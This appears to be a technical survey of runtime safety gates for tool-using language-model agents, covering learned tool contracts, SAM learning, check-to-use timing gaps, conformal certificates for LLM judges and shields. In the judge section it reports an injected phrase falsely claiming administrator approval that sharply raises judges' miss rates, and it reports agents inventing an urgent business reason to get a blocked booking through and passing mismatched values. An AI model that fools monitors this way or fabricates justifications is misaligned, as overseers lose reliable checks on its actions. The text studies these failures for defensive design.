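Documentation often omits what the next step of a task needs. For example, it may describe a calendar search as returning a list of events without mentioning the event identifier that the tool for changing an event requires. *Contract2Tool* (Babu and Iyer, 2026) therefore gives language models both the documentation and traces, which are records of past runs with the state before and after each call. The models use both to write a "contract" for each tool, which lists what the tool requires, what it produces and how risky it is. The software then uses the contracts to decide which tools to show the agent at each step.

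The test used 100 synthetic tools, with hand-written contracts as the correct answers. When Claude Opus 4.8 wrote contracts from documentation alone, the software showed the right next tool in 84% of 283 steps. This rose to 100% when the model also had traces. On 102 complete tasks, agents succeeded 98.0% of the time with the learned contracts, 99.0% with the hand-written ones, and 77.5% when they saw all 100 tools at once.

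The risk labels were much worse. Averaged over several language models, the score for preconditions rose from 0.77 with only the tool's name to 1.00 with documentation, where 1.00 means that none were missing or invented. The accuracy of the risk labels rose only from 0.63 to 0.67. This matters for anyone building a gate, because the risk label is the only field about harm, as in the same authors' *ToolChoiceConfusion*. Traces seem unlikely to fix the labels, because the states before and after a deletion don't show whether anyone needed the file. Babu and Iyer note that risk depends on the user's intent, permissions and company policy, and they want people to review the contracts of tools that send, delete or share things. They offer no proof that a learned contract is correct.

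### SAM learning

Juba, Le and Stern (2021), in *Safe Learning of Lifted Action Models*, do prove something about a learned model. Their method, Safe Action Model (SAM) learning, uses only traces of calls that executed successfully. It starts from the strictest possible model and relaxes it:

1. For each action, list every fact about its parameters, and the negation of every fact, as a precondition. List no effects.
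2. For each recorded call, remove every precondition that was false just before the call.
3. For each recorded call, add as an effect every fact that the call changed.

For example, a model of `delete(f)` might use three predicates, `on_disk(f)`, `backed_up(f)` and `old(f)`, where `old(f)` means that nobody has opened f for a year. The initial list of preconditions contains both `on_disk(f)` and ¬`on_disk(f)`, so no state satisfies it and the model allows no deletions. Now suppose there are three traces.

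| Recorded call | State before the call | Preconditions that remain |
|---|---|---|
| `delete(film.mov)` | `on_disk`, `backed_up`, `old` | `on_disk`, `backed_up`, `old` |
| `delete(song.mp3)` | `on_disk`, `backed_up`, ¬`old` | `on_disk`, `backed_up` |
| `delete(notes.txt)` | `on_disk`, ¬`backed_up`, ¬`old` | `on_disk` |

The first trace also shows the action's effect, which is to make `on_disk(f)` false. Because the model uses a variable for the file, what is learned from `film.mov` applies to every file.

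The theorem concerns what Juba and colleagues call a safe action model. Write pre′ for the learned preconditions and a′(s) for the state that the learned model predicts after action a in state s. Write pre* and a*(s) for the true ones. The learned model is safe if, for every action and state,

if pre′(a) ⊆ s, then pre*(a) ⊆ s and a′(s) = a*(s).

So whenever the learned model allows an action, the action will execute and have exactly the predicted result. SAM learning always produces such a model. A true precondition holds before every successful call, so step 2 never removes it. An effect can be missing from the learned model only if the fact already had its new value before every recorded call. In that case the fact is still listed as a precondition, so the model allows the action only where the missing effect would change nothing.

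This holds for any number of traces, even zero. More traces only reduce the number of false blocks. Let N be the number of ways to apply a predicate to an action's parameters, summed over all actions. Given at least

m ≥ (1/ε)(2N ln 3 + ln(1/δ))

traces, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that no more than a fraction ε of future runs contain a call that the learned model wrongly refuses. The future runs must come from the same distribution as the recorded ones. For `delete` with three predicates, N is 3, and setting ε and δ to 5% gives 192 traces. In practice far fewer may do. On twelve domains from planning competitions, the method found the exact true model from at most two traces.

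Juba and colleagues contrast this with learning methods that only require a model to be consistent with the traces. A model with the right effects and no preconditions is consistent with every possible trace, but it allows every action in every state.

The proof assumes that each action has one predictable result, which excludes a backup program that occasionally writes an unreadable copy. It also assumes that the traces record every fact correctly, since a single trace that wrongly lists `backed_up(f)` as false permanently removes that precondition. Preconditions must be facts joined by "and", and effects must not depend on the state. No call may use the same object for two parameters. If a trace contains `copy(a, a)`, the method can't determine whether file `a` changed because it was the source or the destination. An extended version handles such calls, but its model can grow exponentially.

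### When the traces say "harmless"

"Safe" in this theorem means that an action will do what the model predicts, even if the result is harmful. After the second trace, the learned preconditions happened to match those of the gate that protected `thesis.doc`. The third trace showed that the file system will delete a file with no backup, so the method correctly dropped `backed_up(f)`, which made the model more accurate but less useful as a gate.

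Suppose a reviewer labels each call in the traces as harmless or harmful, and step 2 uses only the harmless ones. The deletion of `notes.txt` destroyed the only copy, so the reviewer labels it harmful and `backed_up(f)` stays on the list. The same proof applies, because a condition that holds before every harmless call also holds before every call labelled harmless, so the method never removes it.

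But the guarantee now depends on the accuracy of the labels. If the reviewer marks the deletion of `notes.txt` as harmless because nobody has missed the file yet, `backed_up(f)` is dropped from the learned precondition and no later trace restores it. Marking a harmless action as harmful causes only some false blocks, so a reviewer in doubt should choose "harmful".

The requirement that preconditions contain no "or" also becomes more serious. Suppose a deletion is harmless if the file has a backup or is temporary. One harmless trace deletes a temporary file without a backup, which removes `backed_up(f)` from the list of preconditions. Another deletes a backed-up file that isn't temporary, which removes `temporary(f)`. The remaining conditions allow the deletion of `thesis.doc`, which is neither backed up nor temporary, so the gate is unsound even though every label was right. The remedy Juba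 and colleagues describe is to start with a list that includes short "or" conditions as well as single facts. "Backed up or temporary" was true in both traces, so it would stay on the list, but the longer list requires many more traces.

No such remedy exists when the model has no predicate for the fact that decides whether a call is harmful. Suppose two files have backups, but the encryption key to one backup has been lost, and no predicate mentions keys. The model then represents both files identically before deletion. If a harmless trace includes deleting the file with the readable backup, the learned preconditions also hold for the other file, and the gate allows its deletion. Neither more traces nor a better algorithm would fix this, because any deterministic gate gives the same answer to the same input.

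Before using the model, a developer should check every harmful trace to see whether the learned preconditions were true before the call labelled harmful. If they were, the vocabulary is too small, the true condition contains an "or", or a record or label is wrong. However, this check detects a missing predicate only after its absence has caused harm.

### Learning rules from failures

Some methods start with a permissive model and tighten it after failures. In work by Cui and colleagues, when a robot tries to put an object into a closed container and fails, a language model adds the precondition that the container must be open. This works for applicability preconditions because a failed attempt has only minor consequences. To learn a safety precondition this way, the agent would first have to cause the harm the precondition is meant to prevent, and someone would have to notice it.

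Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MetaAct*, learn prohibitions from logs of failed and successful runs. In ScienceWorld, a text simulator of school science experiments, focusing on the test object before the thermometer can end the run at once. A language model reads the logs and fills in one of six rule templates, for instance "do A once before B". A fixed program turns the completed template into a check, and another program replays the logs to see what the check would have blocked. It accepts the rule if all of the following hold:

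- The rule blocks at least one action in 30% or more of the failed runs.
- It blocks no more than 15% of the actions that had an effect, counted over the successful and the better failed runs.
- It blocks no more than 10% of the actions in successful runs.

In the main comparison, the share of runs that broke the target rules fell from 70% to 0% in ScienceWorld and from 40% to 1% in WebShop, a simulated online shop. Putting the same rules into the prompt as text left violations at 70% and 39%. This is good evidence for enforcing a rule outside the language model, but weaker evidence that the rules were the right ones, because Zhao and colleagues used the same checks to block violations and to count them. In a separate ScienceWorld test of the method's components, the full method still had a violation rate of 17%.

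The acceptance test mainly limits false blocks, and does so quite well. On held-out runs, accepted rules blocked useful actions in 6.5% of cases, compared with 23.1% for rejected ones. But a rule that catches only a third of the failures can pass, and a failure that fits none of the six templates can't become a rule. Zhao and colleagues claim a guarantee only for the rules that the system has represented. Within that limit, learned rules can compete with hand-written ones. Agents scored 62.1 with learned rules and 55.3 with hand-written rules in ScienceWorld, and 62.1 and 63.6 respectively in WebShop. These scores measure task completion, so they don't show which set of rules would prevent more harm.

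### Writing the rule and learning the effects

SAM learning can contribute to a sound gate without harm labels if people write the safety rule and SAM learns only what the tools do. In the disk example, the rule is that every file must be on the disk or have a backup. Given all three traces, including the deletion of `notes.txt`, SAM learns that `delete(f)` requires `on_disk(f)` and makes it false. Regressing the rule through this effect gives the safety precondition `backed_up(f)`, which the gate checks along with the learned precondition.

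The proof combines two earlier results. The gate allows a call only if the learned preconditions hold and the rule is true in the state that the learned model predicts. By the theorem of Juba and colleagues, the call then produces the predicted state, so the rule is true in the real state too. A tool that appears in no trace has learned preconditions that cannot all hold at once, so the gate blocks it until someone records a trace of its use. The traces can come from a test environment where nothing of value is at risk.

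This division of labour makes sense because people are better placed to decide which outcomes count as harm, and traces are good evidence of what a tool changes. A language model can still suggest extra preconditions, but it shouldn't add effects without a check, because an invented effect such as `backed_up(f)` could make an unsafe action appear safe.

The theorem still depends on its assumptions, and `delete_folder(d)` breaks one of them. SAM learning assumes that a call affects only the objects it names, but a trace of this tool shows `thesis.doc` vanishing when the call named only the folder. When a trace contains such a change, the developer should keep the tool blocked until someone has described its indirect effects. The trace will contain the change only if the recorder captures the whole disk before and after the call. If it captures only the folder, the trace will look normal and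 the learned model will omit the loss of every file inside.

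## Keeping the model's state true to the world

Even if every precondition and effect of `delete(f)` is right, the gate must still determine whether `backed_up(f)` is true each time the agent proposes a deletion. If it wrongly determines that the file is backed up, it allows the call and the file is lost, just as if the precondition were missing.

The abstraction map is supposed to supply these answers. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2026), in *PROBGUARD*, define it for a list of predicates φ₁, …, φₙ in a way that amounts to

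α(w) = (φ₁(w), …, φₙ(w)),

where w is the real state of the agent and its surroundings, and each φᵢ(w) is 1 or 0. The definition assumes that a program can evaluate every predicate on w. A gate has only its own records and the replies of other systems, so in practice it works with an estimate of α(w).

### Tracking the state or querying it

A gate can track the state. It starts from a correct list of facts and updates the list after each call, using the model's effects. Let w be the real state just before one call and w′ the real state just before the next, and read α(w) as the set of true facts. The tracked state stays correct as long as every step satisfies

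α(w′) = (α(w) − eff⁻) ∪ eff⁺.

Once a step breaks this equation, the error remains until a later call happens to overwrite the fact. Here is how `backed_up(thesis.doc)` can drift:

| Time | Event | Does a usable backup exist? | Tracked value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | The agent calls `back_up(thesis.doc)` | yes | true |
| 11:00 | A clean-up job empties the backup folder | no | true |
| 11:30 | The agent proposes `delete(thesis.doc)` | no | true |

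A gate that tracks the state allows the deletion, while one that queries the backup store at 11:30 blocks it. Querying can still fail if the clean-up job runs late. The copy is still there when the gate queries the store at exactly 11:30, but the job removes it two tenths of a second later, and then the deletion runs. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use gap.

Tracking is still the better choice for some facts. Outside systems may have no record of the user revoking the assistant's access this morning, or of how much the assistant has sent Ana today. If only calls that pass through the gate can change a fact, the gate's log is the best record of it. `backed_up(f)` doesn't meet this condition, because people and other programs can change backups too.

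### How often the gap matters

Research on these gaps in language model agents is new, and a 2026 survey, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, lists only two papers on them. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) examined 66 simulated banking, messaging, travel and office tasks by hand. In 56 of them, one call read something that could have changed before a later call relied on it. In the messaging tasks, the two calls were 1.70 seconds apart on average, and combining them into a single tool cut the gap to 0.07 seconds. Combining calls, together with two other measures, reduced the share of executed runs containing a vulnerable sequence from 12% to 8%. These figures count opportunities for harm and don't measure how often harm occurs.

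*Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open-source browser agents on pages that change while the agent is deciding what to do. In one test, the agent is told to buy a ticket for $600 or less, and the price rises from $500 to $700 between when it reads the page and when it clicks. All ten agents failed on at least one of the three kinds of change tested: layout, data such as prices, and codes that expire. Checking the page again just before the click shortened the gap between reading and clicking from seconds to roughly a tenth of a second, but couldn't eliminate it because browsers don't let an outside program freeze a page.

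A gate can query the state after the language model has finished, so its information is much more recent than the agent's when the action runs. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) measured the remaining risk in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, using sixteen operations, such as restarting a job, deleting a file or granting a role, implemented on the PostgreSQL database. When other programs changed the data at random moments, up to 0.2% of attempts did harm if the software checked the state just before writing. Without a check, the figure reached 66.0% in one busy setting.

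The researchers then forced the change to land exactly between the check and the write. Every trial in which the change was harmful ended in an unsafe write. These were 45.5% of all trials, the same rate as with no check. A late query therefore protects well against accidental changes but poorly against anyone who can time the change.

### Making the check part of the action

Databases have long had ways to close the gap. The simplest is a conditional write, which tests a condition and makes the change in one indivisible step:

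```
UPDATE files SET deleted = true
WHERE id = 'thesis.doc' AND backup_ok = true
```

If `backup_ok` has become false, no row matches and nothing changes. A lock makes other programs wait until the check and the write are finished. A serializable transaction lets programs work at the same time, but the database guarantees a result they could have produced by running one after another. If it can't, it cancels a transaction, which then has to start again.

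Zheng and colleagues compared these methods under forced changes, half of them harmful and half harmless, plus some trials with no change.

| Method | Unsafe writes, all trials | Calls blocked after a harmless change | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 45.5% | 0% | 0.22 ms |
| Check, then separate write | 45.5% | 0% | 0.30 ms |
| Write if the record's version number is unchanged | 0% | 80% | 0.10 ms |
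| Write if the safety conditions hold | 0% | 0% | 0.19 ms |
| Serializable transaction | 0% | 0% | 0.68 ms |
| Lock | 0% | 0% | 0.52 ms |
| Permission checked in another system, then conditional write | 9.1% | 0% | 0.32 ms |

The version check is sound here but blocks far too much, because any edit to the record raises the version number. *From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts* (Lyu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes an £80 refund when the limit is £100. The refund is still fine if somebody corrects the customer's name or lowers the limit to £90, but not if the limit drops to £50 or another worker has already paid the refund. A version check blocks the refund in all four cases, whereas a safety precondition blocks it only in the last two. This is a practical argument for having an action model, since the model records which facts a call depends on.

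A conditional write protects only the facts in its condition. In five further tests by Zheng and colleagues, the harmful change concerned a fact that the condition left out, and the write went through every time. In one test, which resembles `delete(f)`, a stored file may be deleted only while no job refers to it, but the references are in a different table. Adding a search of that table to the condition stopped the deletion if a reference already existed. The search didn't stop the deletion in any of the 100 trials where another program was in the middle of adding a reference, because it could run on a snapshot of the data from before the reference appeared. The deletion became safe only when both programs had to take the same lock first, which added about 0.2 milliseconds.

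That repair works only if the other program cooperates. Another company may hold the backup of `thesis.doc`, and its clean-up job won't wait for anyone's lock. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) addresses a similar problem with approvals. Agents often act on an approval they read earlier, and two common toolkits, LangChain and the OpenHands SDK, run an approved call without rereading the approval. For cases where the approval and the data have different owners, the paper proposes a reservation. The approval service issues a short-lived permit for exactly one action, and the system that performs the action uses up the permit in the same step.

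A backup store could offer something similar by placing a hold on a copy so nobody can remove it. The gate would request the hold, test the copy, and then allow the deletion. If the gate tested the copy before requesting the hold, someone could remove the copy in between. The hold also has to outlast the deletion, because from then on the backup is the only copy.

### Predicates that need interpretation

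Some rules depend on facts that no database query can determine, such as whether a customer has given an urgent reason for flying business class. MENTOR, the system in which Anand and colleagues translate manuals into rules, leaves these questions to a separate language model called the labeler. Before the agent's first call, the labeler turns the user's request into an artificial tool call with fixed fields, such as `request_travel(Toronto, Chicago, class=business, urgent=false)`. Later, when a tool returns free text, the labeler picks one label from a short list, or none. For example, it might label a reply about the distance between two cities "500 km or more". An ordinary program then applies the rules to these labels.

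The fixed list simplifies the labeler's job and prevents an odd reply from introducing a kind of fact that the rules don't cover. An odd reply can still cause a wrong label, and the program will then apply its rules correctly to that wrong label. Anand and colleagues tested how much wrong labels matter by running two small open models, Qwen3 and Gemma 4, as agents with different labelers. The table shows the estimated chance that an agent succeeds at a task in all three attempts, for two sets of tasks.

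| Labeler | "Sneaky Sasquatch", Qwen3 / Gemma 4 | Retail, Qwen3 / Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (April 2025) | 80% / 79% | 35% / 31% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 70% / 62% | 39% / 33% |
| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned on GPT-4.1's labels | 68% / 60% | 44% / 28% |
| Five open models without fine-tuning | 2–7% / 5–9% | 35–44% / 25–28% |

In the first set, a poor labeler was worse than having no gate. Without a gate, the same agents succeeded on all five attempts at 33% and 23% of tasks, and succeeding every time is a harder test. In the retail set, the choice of labeler made little difference, perhaps because fewer of those rules depend on free text. The scores combine safety with task completion, so they can't show whether bad labels mostly caused false blocks or false allows. Someone building a gate would want the rates of both errors for each predicate.

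### What a fallible judge can guarantee

Ray's theorem about which rules a gate can enforce assumed that every predicate is correct. Ray also works out what remains when a judge, such as a language model, gives each proposal a score and is sometimes wrong. A miss is a violation that the judge lets through. Suppose a judge rates emails for personal data with these invented frequencies:

| Score | Emails with personal data | Emails without |
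|---|---|---|
| High | 80% | 5% |
| Medium | 18% | 25% |
| Low | 2% | 70% |

Blocking only emails with high scores misses 20% of violations and blocks 5% of harmless emails. Blocking those with medium scores as well cuts the misses to 2% but raises the false blocks to 30%. A developer who wants something in between can block a random half of the medium-scoring emails, which misses 11% of violations and blocks 17.5% of harmless emails.

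Ray's Theorem 2 uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma from statistics to show that these are the best available combinations. The optimal gate ranks scores by how much more common they are among violations than among harmless proposals (here 80/5, 18/25 and 2/70) and blocks the highest-ranked first until the miss rate is low enough. To improve the trade-off, the gate needs information beyond these scores, such as whether the recipient already has the data.

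Small miss rates also add up. If a judge misses each violation with probability β, and an agent makes H violating proposals with independent errors, the chance of at least one false allow is

1 − (1 − β)ᴴ.

With a 1% miss rate and 50 violating proposals, the chance that at least one violation gets through is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or 39.5%. If on average only one proposal in ten is a violation, the chance over 50 proposals falls to about 5%. The higher figure applies to an agent that keeps rewording a forbidden email.

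Ray's Theorem 4 provides a certificate for such a judge. To keep the chance of an unsafe run below δ, the developer sets the judge's threshold so that the expected miss rate is at most δ/H. The H chances of a miss then add up to at most δ, whether or not the errors are independent. The method for choosing the threshold, conformal risk control, uses a set of n known violations. If a threshold would miss k of them, it is acceptable only if

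(k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ δ/H.

With δ at 5% and H at 50, the right-hand side is 0.1%. Meeting that bound takes at least 999 example violations, even if the threshold misses none of them. Calibrating on whole runs removes the division by H but requires a representative sample of runs. With too few examples, the method blocks everything, which satisfies the certificate but makes the agent useless.

In Ray's own experiment, 23 judges scored 132 short task descriptions, 35 of them violations, with half of the data used at a time for calibration. At a 5% target for single decisions, every judge's gate blocked everything, because under the formula 17 or 18 violations can't certify a target below 1/19, or about 5.3%. At a 10% target, the judge Gemma-2-9B missed 1.0% of violations but blocked 78% of harmless tasks. A larger set of examples would make the 5% target possible to certify, but it wouldn't make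 the judge better at telling violations from harmless tasks.

The certificate holds for any distribution of scores, provided that the example violations and those in real use are exchangeable, meaning they could trade places without changing the statistics. A new version of the agent's language model or a new type of customer can break this assumption. Even when it holds, δ is an average over possible sets of examples, so one unlucky set can produce a worse gate.

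An attacker can break the assumption on purpose. Let η be the largest increase in the miss rate, at any threshold, that an attacker can cause by changing the text the judge reads. Ray's Theorem 5 then raises the bound on unsafe runs from δ to δ + Hη. With H at 50, an η of 2% pushes the bound above 100%, which makes it useless. In a test with 11 judges, Ray added a 16-token phrase claiming that an administrator had already approved the action. For eight of the judges, the miss rate at a fixed threshold rose by 20 to 60 percentage points.

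A developer can restore the certificate by calibrating to the stricter target δ/H − η, but this causes more false blocks. It also requires proof that η is below δ/H, which was 0.1% in the example above. Judges that a single sentence can shift by 20 points are far from meeting that requirement. For high-stakes calls, it seems wiser to use a rule that the gate can check exactly, and to let a judge block additional calls but never let its approval replace the rule.

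### Facts that rest on the agent's own word

Sometimes the agent itself supplies a false fact. In the travel tasks of Anand and colleagues, the booking tool rejected business class and replied that an urgent business need was required. Agents without a shield often invented one. A gate that only tests whether the `urgent_reason` field contains text would accept the invented reason. Progent, an earlier system whose generated rules checked only the type of each argument, did not catch it. DynaGuard, a language model trained to judge compliance, blocked it in ten runs and allowed it in two.

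MENTOR takes the fact from the user's request, which the labeler reads before the agent acts. In the one shielded run where the agent still made up a reason, the gate blocked the booking. A user can also lie, but the airline or employer can hold the user responsible.

The same problem affects ordinary data. In a hospital benchmark, agents had to look up a patient's insurance and other details and pass the results to `registerPatient`. Among the runs counted as successful, 68% of Qwen3's and 48% of Llama 3.1's passed values that didn't match the lookups. These runs still counted because the benchmark's scoring ignored the arguments. With a rule that blocks any registration whose statuses differ from the lookup results, no successful run had this fault.

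He and colleagues write such rules in terms of provenance, meaning where a value came from. One of their airline rules requires every refund to follow a lookup of the same reservation, and the refund amount to depend on data from that lookup. Their plans are small programs, so a verifier can trace a value from variable to variable, which it can't do in the same way through a language model's reasoning. If the agent only has to copy a value, comparing it with the tool's result is enough. Dependence is too weak a condition when the agent has to calculate the refund, because twice the ticket price also depends on the ticket price. In that case, the refund tool should do the calculation itself.

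Even version numbers need a trustworthy source. Zheng and colleagues tested a version check that relied on the language model to report the version number it had read. In 43.7% of its proposals, one small model, Phi-4-mini, gave a different number from the one it had read. Sometimes the record had since advanced to that number, so the check passed and allowed an unsafe write. Across three models, this happened in 4.9% of decisions, but it never happened when the software around the model recorded the number instead.

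Tracing a value to a real tool result proves only that the tool returned it. If the tool fetched a web page, whoever wrote the page chose the value. A provenance rule therefore has to specify which tools' results count as evidence for each predicate.

### Checking the result afterwards

After a call, the gate can compare the result with what the model predicted. This postcondition check, like the one in He and colleagues' monitor, tests the tracking equation for one step. For example, after `back_up(thesis.doc)`, the gate can read the copy back before adding `backed_up(thesis.doc)` to the state.

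Checking the model's state against the live system can prevent a second loss after a first. In the earlier example, where the model still listed `film.mov` after its folder was gone, checking the disk would have revealed the error before the agent purged the last backup. A check tied to a call won't detect changes that other people make later, so a gate that tracks state should also compare that state with the live system periodically.

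The check comes too late to stop the call that did the damage. *Atomix* (2026) points out that returning an agent to an earlier checkpoint restores its memory but doesn't take back an email, a booking or an update to a remote system. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) instead holds irreversible effects in a staging area and validates them before they become final. A `delete` tool could work this way by moving files to a holding folder. The gate would compare the folder's contents with what the agent had asked to delete, and a separate `erase` call would destroy the files later. `erase` then needs the safety precondition that `delete` had, and the gate has to check it when the erasure happens, because the backup may have disappeared while the files were waiting.

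## Looking ahead with shields, and when their proofs carry over

The gates described so far check one call at a time, so they can allow a call that leaves no sure way to avoid breaking a rule later. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a 100-litre water tank that must neither overflow nor run dry. An open valve lets in one to two litres per second, and up to one litre per second flows out. To limit wear, the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds. Suppose the tank holds 97 litres and a controller opens the valve. One second later the level is at most 99 litres, so a gate that checks only the next state would allow the call. But the tank may overflow during the following second, and closing the valve early would break the rule about wear.

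A shield avoids such traps by computing in advance the states from which the agent can still prevent every violation. In this example, it forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because three seconds of maximum inflow add 6 litres, which would bring a tank at 94 litres to 100.

### From a rule to a game

*Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) introduced shields for hardware too complex to verify in full. One example is a controller for the traffic lights where a farm road crosses a highway. The two roads must never have green at the same time, both must have red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and both must have red for a moment before green passes from one road to the other. A small automaton can express all three rules with four states: "highway green", "farm road green", "both red" and an error state. Each controller output determines the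 automaton's next state, and a forbidden output leads to the error state.

To plan ahead, a shield also needs a model of what can happen in the environment. Alshiekh and colleagues use a second automaton, the abstraction, which specifies the possible results of each action. For example, if the valve is open and the tank holds 50 litres, it will hold 50, 51 or 52 litres a second later. The abstraction can leave out anything irrelevant to the rule, such as how much energy the tank's heater uses.

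The product of the two automata runs them side by side, so each of its states combines a state of the rule with a state of the environment, such as "valve opened one second ago, 97 litres". The product for the tank has 602 states.

The product then defines a game between two players. The agent picks an action, and the environment picks any result that the abstraction lists. The agent loses if the rule's automaton ever reaches its error state. Treating the environment, such as a water tank, as an opponent covers every listed result, however unlikely. The winning region is the set of states from which the agent can avoid ever losing, whatever the environment does. The shield allows an action only if all its listed results are in the winning region.

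### Solving a game by hand

Write Post(s, a) for the set of states that the abstraction lists as possible results of action a in state s. The algorithm starts with W₀, the set of all states in which no rule is broken, and repeatedly removes the states from which the agent can't be sure of staying in the set:

Wₖ₊₁ = {s ∈ Wₖ : some available action a has Post(s, a) ⊆ Wₖ}.

The iteration stops when a round removes no states, which must happen eventually because the number of states is finite. The remaining set is the winning region W. Bloem and colleagues note that the time needed is proportional to the number of states and transitions.

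Suppose an agent manages a disk that has room for either `film.mov` or a large dataset. The backup store works like the earlier `mirror` tool, but with a delay. After the film is deleted from the disk, the store may mark its copy for erasure on any day. It erases a marked copy a day later unless the film is back on the disk by then. The agent can delete the film, restore it, download the dataset or wait a day, but it can't remove the dataset. The rule is that the film must never be lost.

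| State | Film on disk? | Backup copy | Disk space | Result of `wait` | Results of other calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | kept | full | A | `delete` → B |
| B | no | kept | free | B or C | `restore` → A, `download` → D |
| C | no | marked | free | F | `restore` → A, `download` → E |
| D | no | kept | full | D or E | none |
| E | no | marked | full | F | none |
| F | no | erased | either | F | none |

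1. W₀ is {A, B, C, D, E}, since the film is lost only in F.
2. In E, the only option is to wait, which leads to F. The first round removes E.
3. In D, waiting can lead to E, which is no longer in the set. The second round removes D.
4. From A the agent can wait, and from B and C it can restore the film. The third round removes nothing, so W is {A, B, C}.

The shield therefore allows `delete` in A but blocks `download` in B. A gate that checks only whether the film still exists after the call would allow the download, because the backup copy remains in D. The shield blocks it because there would be no room to restore the film if the store later marked the copy.

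In each round, the algorithm uses regression to find the condition under which each action leads to a state in the current set. It keeps the states that meet this condition for at least one action. A developer can therefore run the algorithm on formulas over predicates instead of a table of states. In this example, W is "the film is on the disk, or it has a backup and there is room to restore it".

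The solution also assumes that something will restore the film in state C. One version of Alshiekh and colleagues' shields can ensure this, because it replaces an unsafe action with a safe one. Bloem and colleagues' hardware shields also substitute outputs, since a circuit has to produce some output at every step. A gate that can only refuse calls can't ensure this. If it refuses every call in C and the agent does nothing, the film is lost after a day.

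For a gate like this, waiting has to be safe in every state of the winning region. That rules out C and E, then B and D, leaving only A, so the gate must block the film's deletion. A developer who wants to allow the deletion has to let the surrounding software call `restore` itself.

If waiting never turns a safe state into an unsafe one, as in the first deletion example, the first round removes nothing, so looking ahead is unnecessary. Shields become useful when there are deadlines, other programs that change things, or actions that commit the agent to further actions.

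### Shields on learning agents

Alshiekh and colleagues built their shields for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Such a program normally has to crash a car to learn that crashing is bad. They tested whether a shield could prevent the crashes without spoiling the learning, in four kinds of simulation:

- A robot visited coloured regions of a grid in a fixed order. It had to avoid walls, and also bombs on one grid and a moving opponent on another.
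- A car learned to drive around a block without hitting a wall.
- A submarine in the Atari game *Seaquest* had to surface before its oxygen ran out, and was not allowed to surface without divers if it had enough oxygen.
- A controller learned to run the water tank with little energy.

The shields for the grids, the car and the tank each took two seconds or less to compute. Shielded agents broke none of the rules, while the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training. Shielded agents also tended to learn faster on the grid, car and tank tasks, but in *Seaquest* the shield made no difference to the score. On the larger grid, the robot found the best path only when it could submit a ranked list of three actions to the shield and received no penalty for unsafe suggestions.

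These experiments are good evidence that a shield need not hurt performance, at least in small simulations. They provide less evidence about safety, because the proof already rules out violations when the model and inputs are correct. The grid shields used exact models of the grids, and the *Seaquest* shield read its inputs from the simulator, while the agent had to learn from pictures of the screen.

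### The condition on the model

The proof carries over to the real environment if the model leaves out nothing that can happen. Let α be the abstraction map from real states to the model's states. For every real state w, every action a that the shield allows there, and every real state w′ that can follow, the condition is

α(w′) ∈ Post(α(w), a).

A model that satisfies this is an over-approximation, because it may list results that never occur but must include every result that does. Two smaller requirements are that α never maps an unsafe real state to a safe model state, and that the shield receives the correct value of α(w).

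Suppose the run starts in a real state w₀ with α(w₀) in W. The claim is that α(wₜ) is in W at every step t.

- For t = 0, this is the assumption about the start.
- Suppose α(wₜ) is in W. The shield allows an action a only if Post(α(wₜ), a) ⊆ W. By the condition, α(wₜ₊₁) is in Post(α(wₜ), a), so it is also in W.

Since W contains only safe states, the real run never becomes unsafe. The algorithm also ensures that every state in W has at least one allowed action, so the shield never blocks every action.

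Suppose a modeller believes that the store never marks copies while the disk is full, and so omits one entry from the table, leaving D as the only result of waiting in D. The second round then keeps D, the winning region becomes {A, B, C, D}, and the shield allows the download. If the store does mark the copy, the real situation corresponds to E, which isn't in Post(D, `wait`). The induction fails at this step and the film is lost a day later, even though the algorithm and the shield both worked correctly.

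After such a surprise, the shield built by Alshiekh and colleagues allows every action. Their construction counts any observation that contradicts the abstraction as a win for the agent, since the shield only has to work in environments that fit its model. Every later action therefore leads to a "winning" state. This is consistent with their theorem, but it's the wrong behaviour for a gate in front of real files, which should stop the agent and alert somebody.

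The over-approximation condition brings back the frame and qualification problems. A list of results, like the ↔ in Reiter's axioms, implies that nothing else can happen. Omitting E from the results of waiting in D is a frame error, because the modeller overlooked something that changes while the agent does nothing. The entry "`restore` → A" in state C raises the qualification problem, because it holds only if no network failure, broken cable or lost password delays the restore until the store has erased the copy.

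The modeller can drop that assumption by adding F to the possible results of `restore` in C. The algorithm then removes C, and W shrinks to {A, B}. The agent may still delete the film, but it can no longer wait in B, because the store might mark the copy overnight. It has to restore the film the same day, so adding one result, perhaps a very unlikely one, removes nearly all the benefit of deleting it.

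In the extreme case, a model that lists every state as a possible result of every action always satisfies the condition, but its winning region is empty, so the shield allows nothing. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shields interfere as little as possible, but only relative to a given abstraction. The shield blocks an action only when the action would be dangerous in some environment that fits the abstraction, but the action may be safe in the real environment. A coarser abstraction leads to more of these false blocks.

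### Accepting some risk

If every restore has a tiny chance of failing, a shield that insists on certainty may be too strict to use. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, therefore give each possible result a probability. The model becomes a Markov decision process, in which an action and the current state determine the chances of each next state. For each action a, a program computes val(a), the lowest achievable probability of reaching an unsafe state after a. The shield allows a if

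δ × val(a) ≤ the smallest val of any available action,

where δ is a number between 0 and 1. If δ is 0.5 and the safest action carries a 2% risk, the shield allows actions with a risk of up to 4%. With δ = 1 it allows only the safest actions, and with δ = 0 it blocks nothing.

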